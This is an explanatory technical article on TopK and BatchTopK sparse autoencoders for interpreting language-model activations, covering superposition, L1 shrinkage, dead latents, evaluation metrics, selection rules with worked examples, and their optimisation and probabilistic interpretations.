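# TopK and BatchTopK sparse autoencoders

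## Sparse autoencoders and the trouble with a sparsity penalty

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts that a person can understand. It has one wide hidden layer and is trained to reproduce the activations using only a few non-zero hidden units. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs set the number of non-zero units directly. TopK keeps the same number for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) took this method from Makhzani and Frey's 2013 "k-sparse" autoencoder and applied it to language models. BatchTopK, introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), fixes only the average number over many tokens. Both methods replace the sparsity penalty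 used in earlier SAE training, and their design is mostly a response to that penalty's defects.

### More features than dimensions

For each token, a language model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at every layer. Pythia-70M, a small open model, has 512 numbers in its residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Interpreting a network one neuron at a time, by looking for what makes each neuron's value large, often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts.

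The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, in which the model represents each feature, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in activation space. The activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when there are more features than neurons, the pigeonhole principle rules out one neuron per feature. A space of d dimensions also has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so with more than d features some directions must overlap, and a readout along one of them picks up interference from the others. Representing the extra features is worth the interference when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most tokens, because overlapping features then seldom occur together.

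Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case of superposition. Two independent features, each present (value 1) with probability p and otherwise absent (value 0), share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. The first feature is read by applying ReLU to h, which replaces negative values with zero, and the second by applying ReLU to −h. The readout is wrong only when both features are present, because then h = 0 and both look absent. At p = 0.01 that happens on one token in 10,000, and the readout captures about 99% of each feature's variance. The expected squared error, summed over the two features, is 2p² = 0.0002. Giving the whole dimension to one feature and ignoring the other would give an error of p = 0.01, fifty times as much. Without the ReLU, a linear readout never captures more than half of each feature's variance, however rare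 the features are. Three features can similarly share two dimensions, at angles of 120° to each other, and a ReLU readout is exact whenever only one of them is active. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and no decoder can distinguish the result from an input with no active features.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small ReLU networks learn such arrangements in training. As features get sparser, the networks pack more of them into shared dimensions at nearly right angles, a pattern that *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also describes. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise from these toy networks to real language models. Polysemantic neurons do not settle whether real models use superposition either. Shi and colleagues point out that two perpendicular features, rotated by 45°, also make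 every neuron respond to both.

### What the autoencoder computes

If an activation of 512 numbers mixes thousands of features, a method such as principal component analysis cannot list them, because it returns at most 512 components. An SAE has no such ceiling. Let x be an activation with d entries, and let m be the number of latents, the SAE's hidden units, with m usually much larger than d. In the standard form the encoder and decoder are

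z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc is the encoder matrix, with m rows and d columns. Each row is the direction that one latent responds to. The vector b_enc holds one offset per latent, and b_dec is a centre of d numbers that the encoder subtracts first and the decoder adds back at the end. The expression inside the ReLU gives each latent's pre-activation. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which gives z, the m latent activations. W_dec is the decoder matrix, with d rows and m columns. The reconstruction x̂ equals b_dec plus the sum of zᵢdᵢ over all latents, where dᵢ is the i-th column of W_dec. These columns form the dictionary. If 40 latents are active on a token, the SAE reconstructs that token's activation as the centre plus 40 scaled directions.

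The language model stays frozen, and the SAE is trained only on its activations, collected over a large body of text. The SAE isn't given a list of concepts to find, so it helps to distinguish a "latent", a unit of the SAE, from a "feature", something the model itself is supposed to represent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the two can differ. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, six features in all. A small SAE might learn one latent for each feature and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one can learn nine latents, one per combination, and use a single latent for the same input. The second description is sparser, so training for sparsity favours it, even though "blue square" is not one of the model's six features.

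### The penalty and its indirect control of sparsity

Reconstruction alone would not make z sparse. The natural addition is a charge for every active latent, that is, a charge on L0, the number of non-zero entries of z. But L0 is a count. It does not change when an activation moves slightly, so it supplies no gradient, and gradient descent has nothing to follow. The standard recipe substitutes the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the activations:

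loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty, so raising it makes z sparser and the reconstruction worse.

The L0 that a given λ produces depends on the model, the layer, the dictionary size and the scale of the activations, and is known only after training. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small with the same coefficient and dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. Average L0 was 35.2 for the smallest and 43.9 for the largest, with small fluctuations in between. The differences across models are far larger. Bussmann and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs, a later design that also uses a penalty coefficient, aiming for L0 levels of about 16, 32 and 64. They used coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma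 2 2B, a larger model from Google. To reach a chosen L0, researchers therefore run a sweep, training several SAEs with different λ and keeping the one whose L0 is closest.

A sparsity penalty also makes SAE designs harder to compare. An SAE that may use more latents will nearly always reconstruct better, so a comparison between one design at L0 = 40 and another at L0 = 50 partly measures the effect of the extra ten latents. Gao and colleagues wanted to compare activation functions at L0 = 128, but they could set L0 exactly only for TopK and had to interpolate between trained SAEs for the rest. Plotting error against L0 for each design and comparing whole curves avoids this problem, but it requires many training runs.

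A sparsity penalty can also target a specific L0. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, describes a variant with the penalty λ(L0/L0* − 1)², where L0* is the desired L0, and reports training SAEs close to that target. Bussmann and colleagues say that an explicit sparsity cannot be set for JumpReLU SAEs, which is true of those trained with the ordinary penalty but not of all JumpReLU SAEs.

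### Shrinkage

The L1 term charges for the size of an activation as well as for its presence, and this biases the sizes downward. One latent is enough to see it. Suppose the true strength of a feature is x, the decoder direction is already right, and the SAE only has to choose an activation a ≥ 0. It minimises

(a − x)² + λa

Setting the derivative 2(a − x) + λ to zero gives a = x − λ/2, so with x = 3 and λ = 1 the best activation is 2.5. The reconstruction error is then 0.25 and the penalty is 2.5, for a total loss of 2.75. An activation of 3 would reconstruct x perfectly, but its penalty would bring the total loss to 3, so training favors the smaller activation and the less accurate reconstruction.

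The loss subtracts the same amount whatever x is, so weak features lose the largest fraction of their strength. A strength of 10 becomes 9.5, a strength of 1 becomes 0.5, and anything below 0.5 becomes 0. The same penalty causes the same shrinkage in the Lasso, a regression method. Wright and Sharkey (2024), who derived the one-latent result for SAEs in *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, found that reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the input's length in every layer of Pythia-70M but the last. Their derivation also predicts that shrinkage doesn't depend on how often a feature occurs, because the feature's probability multiplies both terms of the loss and cancels. But in the layer they examined most closely, frequent latents needed larger corrections than rare ones. The one-latent model evidently omits something, likely interference between latents.

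In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) tested whether scaling the activations back up after training would correct the shrinkage. They took an SAE trained with an L1 penalty on a one-layer language model, froze its directions, and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but improved reconstruction much less than their redesigned SAE did. They concluded that most of the remaining gap came from the directions, because training with the L1 penalty had produced a worse encoder and dictionary, which rescaling could not fix.

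Training can also lower the L1 penalty without making the activations sparser. Halving every latent activation and doubling the length of every decoder column halves the penalty, but leaves L0, the product W_dec z and the reconstruction unchanged. Repeating this brings the penalty towards zero. Training recipes prevent this by holding every decoder column at length one. Another remedy is to multiply each activation by the length of its decoder column before summing, so that the two changes cancel.

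Two SAE designs address shrinkage while keeping a sparsity penalty. A gated SAE determines whether each latent is active and estimates its magnitude separately. It applies the L1 penalty only to the path that determines whether the latent is active. A JumpReLU SAE replaces ReLU with a function that returns the pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds a positive threshold θ and returns zero otherwise. Each latent has its own learned θ. The training loss penalizes L0 directly, using an approximate gradient near the threshold.

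The jump is useful because pre-activations are noisy. In the illustration that Rajamanoharan and colleagues give for JumpReLU, a latent's pre-activation is high when its feature is present and low, though sometimes still positive, when the feature is absent. An ordinary ReLU keeps those small positive values, so the latent can activate when its feature is absent. Lowering the offset b_enc removes them but reduces the true activations by the same amount, which is shrinkage again. A threshold removes the small values without changing the large ones. Both designs still have a λ to tune. TopK and BatchTopK also separate selection from magnitude, but they don't need this coefficient.

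### Dead latents

Some latents stop firing during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues follow the usual convention of counting a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Latents die partly because ReLU passes no gradient to a latent whose pre-activation is always negative (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026, *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*). A dead latent takes up memory and computation but contributes nothing, so the dictionary is effectively smaller than its nominal size.

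Gao and colleagues cite an SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. In their own experiments without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died, and reconstruction was substantially worse. Unlike shrinkage, dead latents remain a problem when the L1 penalty is removed. Keeping only the largest pre-activations also leaves the other latents with no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so TopK and BatchTopK both add a loss term to address this.

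### How researchers score an SAE

Comparisons between SAE designs often use four measures. One is L0, defined above for a single token and averaged here over many. In a TopK SAE, L0 is the same for every token, but in most other designs it varies.

Normalized mean squared error (normalized MSE) divides the SAE's average squared error by the error of a trivial competitor that always predicts the mean activation x̄:

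normalized MSE = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

A normalized squared error of zero means perfect reconstruction, one means the reconstruction is no better than predicting the mean, and 0.2 means a fifth of the variance is unexplained. Dividing by the variance makes errors easier to compare between layers with different activation scales. But squared error weights a direction by how much it varies, which may differ from how much the language model uses it.

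Cross-entropy degradation measures more directly how well the reconstruction x̂ works in place of the original activation. One runs the language model on text, replaces its activation at the chosen layer with x̂, lets the remaining layers run, and records how much the model's cross-entropy rises. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss of a language model, the average negative log-probability it gives to the actual next token. Some papers report the result as "loss recovered", where 0% means replacing the activation with zeros and 100% means leaving it untouched. Zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this scale. The largest SAE of Gao and colleagues, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4's loss with the reconstruction in place matched that of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

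These numbers don't measure whether the latents mean anything. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE could give every possible activation its own latent and so reach perfect reconstruction with L0 = 1, without any structure in its dictionary. Sparse probing tests for meaning by measuring how well one latent, or a handful, predicts a known yes-or-no label, such as whether a text is positive in sentiment. Gao and colleagues used 61 such classification tasks. For each task, they fitted a logistic regression to every latent separately and kept the best score. A good score suggests that the SAE has given the concept its own latent instead of spreading it over many. The test takes little compute, but it covers only concepts that someone thought to label, and it assumes that the language model divides its input into the same concepts.

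## How TopK and BatchTopK select active latents

Autoencoders with a fixed number of active hidden units were developed before they were used to interpret language models. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) trained small autoencoders on MNIST handwritten digits, NORB photographs of toys and 8 × 8 patches of natural images. They wanted to learn features that would help a classifier and to see what sparsity could achieve without any other constraint. Their network computes its hidden values with a linear map, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. This selection is the only non-linear step, and the encoder and decoder share weights. Some earlier methods instead penalised hidden units for being active too often over the whole training set, which doesn't guarantee a sparse code for any particular image.

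On MNIST, with 1,000 hidden units, a simple classifier using the features had an error rate of 1.35% at k = 25, 1.54% at k = 40 and 2.10% at k = 10. The error rate with a denoising autoencoder, which learns by restoring corrupted images, was 1.95%. With a large k the units learned short local strokes, while with k = 10 they learned shapes so close to whole digits that they no longer split an image into parts. For the best MNIST result, Makhzani and Frey also kept 3k units active at test time instead of k.

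With a small k, the network assigned each group of similar images to its own hidden unit in the first few passes over the data, much as a clustering algorithm would. Those units continued to have the largest activations and kept improving, while the others received no gradient and died. Makhzani and Frey therefore lowered k gradually, so that every unit had a good chance of being selected before k became small. To reach k = 15, they reduced k linearly from 100 over the first half of training and held it at 15 for the second half.

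Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied the TopK rule to language models in June 2024. They used separate encoder and decoder weights and a constant k, and they dealt with dead latents through initialisation and an auxiliary loss instead of a schedule. They also identified the rule's main weakness, writing that forcing every token to use exactly k latents is "likely suboptimal" and that a limit on the average would be better. BatchTopK limits the average. Bussmann and colleagues first described it in a 2024 forum post, warning that their result came from a single sweep and might be a fluke, and presented it at a NeurIPS workshop that December.

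### A TopK training step

Each step takes a batch of n activations, one per token. In the notation used above, with m latents, the step runs as follows:

```
for each activation x in the batch:
    p     = W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc     # m pre-activations
    S     = the k latents with the largest p
    z[i]  = max(p[i], 0) if i is in S, otherwise 0
    x_hat = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = average of ‖x − x_hat‖² + small auxiliary loss
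change the weights along the gradient of the loss
rescale each column of W_dec to length 1
```

The max in the line that computes z[i] is an optional ReLU. When a token has fewer than k positive pre-activations, the ReLU leaves it with fewer than k active latents, instead of letting it keep some negative pre-activations and subtract the corresponding directions. Gao and colleagues included the ReLU in their code, but their training curves were indistinguishable with and without it because the k largest values are almost always positive at reasonable k.

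The loss is squared error alone, apart from the auxiliary loss for dead latents. In the one-latent example of shrinkage, removing the L1 term leaves (a − x)², which is smallest at a = x, so a feature of strength 3 gets an activation of 3 instead of 2.5. Gao and colleagues checked for shrinkage in trained SAEs by freezing the decoder and the set of active latents and searching for the activation values that minimised the error. The best values were larger on average than the encoder's for ReLU SAEs, but showed no such bias for TopK SAEs.

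The squared error produces gradients only for the latents in S and for the centre b_dec. Let r = x − x̂ be the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses. For an active latent i, with encoder direction wᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, the gradients of one token's squared error are

gradient for dᵢ = −2 zᵢ r

gradient for wᵢ = −2 (dᵢ · r)(x − b_dec)

Gradient descent moves a latent's decoder direction dᵢ towards the residual r, the part of the input missing from the reconstruction, in proportion to the latent's activation. If dᵢ · r is positive, the encoder direction moves towards the input, so the latent will respond more strongly to it next time. If the latent has overshot, dᵢ · r is negative and the response weakens.

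For a latent outside S, zᵢ is zero and stays zero under any small change to its weights, so both gradients are zero. The latent ranked k + 1 might have reduced the error more than the one ranked k, but the gradient can't reflect this because it depends only on the selected latents. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents with k = 32, each token trains about one latent in 4,000. Gao and colleagues mostly used batches of 131,072 tokens, which at those settings gives each latent 32 selections per batch on average, but the rarest latents may be selected far less often. A latent that never ranks among any token's top k changes only through the auxiliary loss.

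Selection also reduces computation. Once the rule has chosen S, the decoder needs only k of its m columns, and the gradient calculations shrink in the same way. Gao and colleagues wrote specialised GPU routines for this and estimated a theoretical reduction in computation of up to a factor of six. The encoder's forward pass must still compute all m pre-activations to rank them.

### A threshold for each token

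Keeping the k largest values is the same as applying a threshold chosen separately for each token. Any threshold between a token's k-th and (k+1)-th largest pre-activations leaves exactly k values above it, unless those two are equal, in which case a tie-break is needed. Gao and colleagues describe a TopK SAE without the encoder offset b_enc as a JumpReLU SAE whose threshold adjusts to each example. An ordinary JumpReLU SAE has a separate threshold θ for each latent, fixed across tokens, whereas a TopK SAE has one threshold for all latents, which changes from token to token. A pre-activation of 1.5 may therefore be large enough to make a latent active on one token but not on another.

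In a ReLU SAE, a latent's offset determines how strong its input must be before it activates. Under TopK, adding the same amount to every offset leaves the selection unchanged, so only differences between latents' offsets can affect it. This may partly explain why the encoder offset, b_enc, matters so little in TopK. In an SAE on GPT-2 Small with roughly 130,000 latents and k = 32, Gao and colleagues found that removing b_enc did not change the final error, though training converged slightly more slowly. They suspected that the encoder's learning rate might explain the slowdown but did not investigate.

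How they initialized training mattered more. They set b_dec to the geometric median of a sample of activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. They drew the decoder directions at random, with length one, and pointed each encoder direction the same way as its decoder direction, so that every latent began by adding back the direction it detected. The two could then differ as training went on. Matching the directions reduced the error substantially. They also scaled the encoder so that the first reconstructions had about the same length as the inputs, but this had no effect when the directions matched and hurt slightly when they did not.

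The last line of the pseudocode rescales the decoder columns to length one. TopK has no L1 penalty that training could reduce by lengthening the columns, so the rescaling is optional, but Gao and colleagues kept it because it lowered the error a little. *Training SAEs* (Stevens, 2025) notes that it also makes activations comparable between latents. Each latent's activation then equals the length of the vector it adds, so TopK keeps the k largest contributions. Before each update, both recipes also remove the part of the gradient that points along a column, since it would only change the column's length, which the rescaling would undo.

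### Selecting across the batch

BatchTopK changes the scope of the ranking. It puts the pre-activations of all n tokens in one pool and keeps the n × k largest:

```
P     = n × m table of pre-activations, one row per token
P     = max(P, 0)
S     = the n·k positions with the largest values anywhere in P
Z     = P at the positions in S, 0 everywhere else
X_hat = each row of Z decoded as before

loss, weight update and rescaling as in TopK
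```

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the method as applying ReLU first, then joining the results into one vector of n × m values and keeping only the largest. Applying ReLU after the selection would give the same result, because ReLU never reverses the order of two values. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines S as the set of n × k token–latent pairs with the largest total activation, with no limit on how many pairs may come from one token. In Bussmann and colleagues' experiments with batches of 4,096 tokens, 12,288 latents and k = 32, BatchTopK keeps 131,072 of about 50 million pre-activations. The average is exactly 32 per token, but a single token can have none or several times that number. One of their trained SAEs used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

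BatchTopK also selects latents with a threshold, but every token and every latent in the batch share it. *Priors in Time* (2025) expresses the difference from TopK in terms of Lagrange multipliers, which act as a penalty λ on each active latent. If the decoder directions are perpendicular and have length one, and each pre-activation equals the true strength of its direction, then keeping a latent with activation a reduces the squared error by a². The latent is therefore worth keeping when a² is greater than λ, which means that a must exceed √λ. TopK in effect finds a separate λ for each token, at which exactly k latents are worth keeping, while BatchTopK finds one λ for the whole batch. In both methods, k and the data determine λ, so the researcher doesn't have to search for it.

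BatchTopK uses the same gradient formulas as TopK, summed over the selected pairs. Whether a pair is in S depends on the other tokens in the batch, but this dependence adds no term to the gradient. A small change in one token's pre-activation leaves S unchanged except at an exact tie, where it can swap one pair for another. If a token has no pair in S, its reconstruction is b_dec, and its reconstruction error updates only b_dec.

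### A batch of three tokens

The table shows an example with three tokens, five latents and k = 2. Each row lists one token's pre-activations in descending order, so the first number may belong to different latents in different rows.

| Token | Pre-activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0, 4.0, 3.5, 3.0, 0.2 | 5.0, 4.0 | 5.0, 4.0, 3.5, 3.0 |
| B | 2.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 2.0, 0.6 | 2.0 |
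| C | 3.2, 1.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 3.2, 1.5 | 3.2 |

TopK needs a different threshold for each row. The threshold can be anywhere between 3.5 and 4.0 for A, 0.3 and 0.6 for B, and 0.4 and 1.5 for C. TopK discards A's 3.5 but keeps B's 0.6. BatchTopK keeps the six largest values in the whole batch, which are 5.0, 4.0, 3.5, 3.2, 3.0 and 2.0. Four of these are in A, one is in B and one is in C. Applying any single threshold between 1.5 and 2.0 to all three rows gives the same result.

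With perpendicular directions, as above, a token's squared error is the sum of the squares of its discarded values. TopK's error is 21.29 on A, 0.10 on B and 0.17 on C, for a total of 21.56. BatchTopK's errors are 0.04, 0.46 and 2.42, for a total of 2.92. BatchTopK's total is 86% lower because its error on A is much smaller, although its errors on B and C are larger than TopK's. Under these assumptions, no other choice of six values gives a lower total. Real decoder directions overlap, so keeping the largest pre-activations may not give the lowest error.

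Under BatchTopK, C's code also depends on the other tokens in the batch. If a weaker token with pre-activations of 1.0, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 replaces A, the six largest values in the batch are 3.2, 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5. Each token then has two active latents, and C's latent at 1.5 becomes active again. If A stays and a second token with the same values as A replaces B, the six largest values are 5.0, 5.0, 4.0, 4.0, 3.5 and 3.5, and C has no active latents. C's own activation is the same in all three batches.

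A batch of three exaggerates the effect. In a batch of thousands of tokens from many texts, replacing one token barely changes the cut-off. But someone using the trained SAE may want to study a single sentence or a batch from one document, and a latent should not switch off because of unrelated text. After training, BatchTopK therefore uses a fixed global threshold instead of selecting latents across the batch.

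### Long activations and normalisation

Token A gets four latents because its pre-activations are large. This may be because it contains more features than the other tokens, which would justify the extra latents, or because its activation vector is longer. Ignoring offsets, a pre-activation is the inner product of the centred input and the encoder direction, which equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. As *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) points out, a long input can therefore get a larger pre-activation than a shorter one that is better aligned with the latent's direction. For example, an input with a cosine of 0.05 gets the same pre-activation as one a tenth as long with a cosine of 0.5.

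Gao and colleagues found that in most layers of GPT-2 Small, the residual stream activation at the first position of a text is more than ten times as long as those at later positions. Earlier work had linked these large activations to the attention mechanism's use of the first position as a default target. They are unusually easy to reconstruct, so they don't seem to need many latents. Length may be a poor guide to importance more generally. *Size Doesn't Matter* reports that swapping the directions of two random tokens' activations changed the language model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping their lengths, as measured by KL divergence.

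Normalising each activation to length one before it reaches the SAE removes this source of inequality. In the three-token example, suppose the five latents fully account for each activation and b_dec and b_enc are zero. The lengths are 7.89 for A, 2.11 for B and 3.56 for C. Dividing each row by its length gives 0.63, 0.51, 0.44, 0.38 and 0.03 for A, 0.95 and 0.28 for the first two values of B, and 0.90 and 0.42 for the first two of C. The six largest values now include three from A, one from B and two from C. A still has the most active latents because its length is spread mainly over four latents, but C's second latent now ranks above A's fourth.

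Gao and colleagues normalised their inputs to length one for TopK. Under TopK, a longer activation can't use more than k latents, but it has larger squared errors and so influences training more. Under BatchTopK, length affects both the number of latents and the influence on training. Bussmann and colleagues also normalised the inputs in the GPT-2 experiments they first posted. They found that the marker at the start of each text used very few latents, and took this as evidence that BatchTopK uses few latents for activations that contain little information. Because every input had length one, the marker could not have gained latents through its length, so the result doesn't show what would happen with raw activations.

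Not every kind of normalisation has this effect. Stevens recommends scaling a dataset so that the average length of its activations is √d. This multiplies every activation by the same constant, which can make training settings easier to transfer between models but doesn't change the ratio of A's length to C's. Even normalising each token separately doesn't help with latents that have large activations whenever they fire, because a single ranking places an activation of 3 above one of 2 whatever the two latents represent. Oozeer and Prakash (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, call the resulting risk an "activation lottery", in which rare, high-magnitude features crowd out smaller but more informative ones.

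### The settings that remain

Removing λ lets researchers train an SAE at a chosen L0 in one run, but they still have to choose L0. Bussmann and colleagues tried k = 16, 32 and 64. The documentation for SAELens, a library for training SAEs, gives a default of 100 for both methods (Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*). It labels TopK a "legacy" architecture and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU for most purposes. Neither selection rule indicates how many features a typical activation contains, so researchers have to justify k on other grounds or train at several values and compare.

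Dictionary size is a separate decision. Bussmann and colleagues used between 3,072 and 24,576 latents on GPT-2 Small, while Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million on GPT-4. Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate at which training still converged was proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of latents, so quadrupling the dictionary size roughly halves that rate. They also found that the number of training tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as m^0.6 on GPT-2 Small, or about 50% for each doubling of the dictionary.

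The auxiliary loss has three settings: how long a latent must be inactive before it counts as dead, how many dead latents the loss uses, and the loss's weight, α. Gao and colleagues typically used 10 million tokens, 512 latents and 1/32, and reported that training was not very sensitive to the last two. Unlike λ, the coefficient α does not determine L0.

In TopK, batch size affects only the optimisation. After adjusting the other settings, Gao and colleagues found that SAEs trained to convergence reached about the same error at different batch sizes. In BatchTopK, batch size is also part of the selection rule, because it determines how many tokens share a threshold. With one token per batch, the method is identical to TopK, and with larger batches the threshold varies less from batch to batch. Bussmann and colleagues used batches of 4,096 tokens throughout and left the effect of other batch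 sizes to later work.

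## What the mathematics says a fixed budget assumes

TopK and BatchTopK each solve a small optimisation problem exactly. The two problems show why a fixed threshold can replace BatchTopK's selection but not TopK's, and what each rule assumes about the features in an activation.

### Selection as a projection

Let p be the vector of m pre-activations for one token. TopK returns the code z that solves

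minimise ½‖z − p‖², where z has no negative entries and at most k non-zero ones

Half the squared distance between the code z and the pre-activations is a sum with one term per latent. If a latent's pre-activation u is positive, its term is zero when z keeps u and u²/2 when z replaces it with zero. If u is negative, the closest permitted value is zero, because z cannot be negative. With at most k non-zero entries allowed, the distance is smallest when z keeps the k largest positive pre-activations, which is TopK with its optional ReLU. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls this a projection because it finds the nearest point in a set of permitted codes. Ordinary ReLU is the same projection without the limit on non-zero entries.

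This code is the nearest one to the pre-activations, but it may not give the best reconstruction of the activation x. It does if the decoder directions are perpendicular, have length one and match the encoder's. Suppose instead that x = (2, 1) and that three latents have the directions (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) in both encoder and decoder. Ignoring offsets, their pre-activations are 2, 2.2 and 1. With k = 2, TopK keeps 2 and 2.2 and reconstructs (3.76, 1.32), a squared error of 3.2. Keeping 2 and 1 would reproduce x exactly. A trained encoder can avoid some of these mistakes by learning directions that differ from the decoder's.

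### One limit for the whole batch

BatchTopK solves the same problem for a table P of pre-activations from n tokens. It finds the table Z nearest to P that has no negative entries and at most n × k non-zero entries. The argument above still applies, with all the tokens' pre-activations in one pool.

The threshold appears when a charge μ for each non-zero entry replaces the limit:

½‖Z − P‖² + μ × (number of non-zero entries of Z − n × k)

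This μ is the Lagrange multiplier that all tokens in the batch share. It is half the λ used earlier, because the squared error now has a factor of ½. A positive value u survives when u²/2 exceeds μ, that is, when u exceeds √(2μ). Raising μ from zero removes the smallest values first, so unless there is a tie, some μ leaves exactly n × k values.

In the three-token example, the smallest value BatchTopK keeps is 2.0 and the largest it drops is 1.5, so any μ between 1.125 and 2 gives its selection. TopK has a separate limit, and therefore a separate multiplier, for each token. Its μ must be between 6.125 and 8 for token A, between 0.045 and 0.18 for B, and between 0.08 and 1.125 for C. These ranges share no common value, so no single threshold can reproduce TopK's choices. Moving one of B's two places to A would add 0.18 to the objective and remove 6.125. TopK's separate limits prevent that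 exchange, while BatchTopK makes every exchange that lowers the objective.

Because μ barely changes between large, mixed batches, the global threshold can replace the selection after training, but the encoder then keeps n × k values only on average. The resulting encoder is a JumpReLU with the same threshold for every latent. The derivation doesn't give the threshold's value, so researchers estimate it from data.

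### Encoders as one step of sparse coding

Sparse coding is the older problem of describing an input with a few entries of a known dictionary. Given a decoder W_dec and centre b_dec, it looks for the code z that minimises

½‖x − W_dec z − b_dec‖² + λR(z)

where R is a penalty that favours sparse codes. A standard algorithm, the proximal gradient method, repeats two operations. It moves z a short way along the direction that reduces the squared error, giving a vector u. It then replaces u with the vector v that minimises ½‖v − u‖² + λR(v), with λ multiplied by the step size. This replacement is the "proximal" part, and it can handle penalties that have no useful gradient, such as L0.

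Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, start this algorithm at z = 0 and take one step of size one. The gradient part gives u = W_decᵀ(x − b_dec), a linear function of the input. Replacing W_decᵀ with a learned matrix and the constant term with a learned offset turns u into the SAE's pre-activations. The proximal part becomes the activation function, which depends on the penalty:

| Penalty, for codes with no negative entries | Activation function |
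|---|---|
| λ times the sum of the entries (L1) | ReLU with an offset: max(u − λ, 0) |
| λ times the number of non-zero entries (L0) | JumpReLU: u if u ≥ √(2λ), otherwise 0 |
| None up to k non-zero entries, infinite beyond k | TopK |

In the ReLU row, every surviving value shrinks by λ. The other two rows leave surviving values unchanged. JumpReLU's cut-off has the same form as BatchTopK's, and using the pooled limit as the penalty gives BatchTopK.

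Zhu and colleagues present this as a principled explanation for why TopK and JumpReLU outperform ReLU. The explanation identifies the penalty behind each function, but a single step solves the problem only crudely. When the decoder columns have length one, the algorithm's usual guarantee of progress holds only for step sizes up to about d/m. For SAEs with 16 latents per dimension, like those in *AbsTopK*, that limit is 1/16 instead of 1. The learned encoder weights must compensate for the missing steps, and Zhu and colleagues suggest encoders with several steps as future work.

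### Opposite directions and AbsTopK

All three penalties in the table rule out negative codes. Zhu and colleagues object that many concepts are two-sided, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. If a language model represents such a pair as +d and −d along a single direction, a non-negative code needs two latents with opposite decoder directions. They therefore drop the condition z ≥ 0. The resulting rule, which they call AbsTopK, keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. One of their latents is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

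They trained TopK, JumpReLU and AbsTopK SAEs on two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most sparsity levels. Across six benchmark tasks in eight model-and-layer settings, it had the best score in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost seven. Its most consistent advantage over TopK was in removing a spurious correlation, such as one between gender and profession, from a classifier. It scored 0.04 to 0.09 higher on this task in every setting. In sparse probing, TopK beat AbsTopK in two settings, 0.84 to 0.81 on one layer of Qwen3 4B and 0.61 to 0.57 on one layer of Pythia-70M.

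They also used the latents to steer models towards safer answers and compared the results with difference-in-means, a method that computes one direction from labelled examples. AbsTopK scored higher than TopK on both safety and general knowledge in all four settings. Compared with difference-in-means, AbsTopK scored higher on safety in one setting (81.3 to 80.6) and 0.3 to 1.0 points lower in the other three, while its general knowledge scores were equal or slightly higher.

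These gains don't establish that the models' features are two-sided. An AbsTopK SAE with m latents is equivalent to a TopK SAE with 2m latents in which every direction has an exact opposite. The comparison gave both methods the same m, so AbsTopK had twice as many directions to choose from. A TopK SAE with 2m latents would be a fairer control. Splitting a two-sided concept into two latents takes an extra place in the dictionary but doesn't use more of the budget, because only one of the two needs to be active on a token. It is also unclear what a negative activation would mean for a feature such as "this text is in French".

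### The prior behind each rule

*Priors in Time* restates these penalties as probabilities. If reconstruction errors are Gaussian, minimising squared error plus a penalty gives the most probable code under a prior proportional to exp(−penalty). A prior states which codes are likely before one sees the activation. The paper derives the following:

| Rule | Active latents per token | Which latents | Size of each activation |
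|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | No set number | Each independent of the others | Small values most likely |
| TopK | Exactly k | Every set of k equally likely | Uniform over a range |
| BatchTopK | Varies, with mean k | Every set of a given size equally likely | Uniform over a range |
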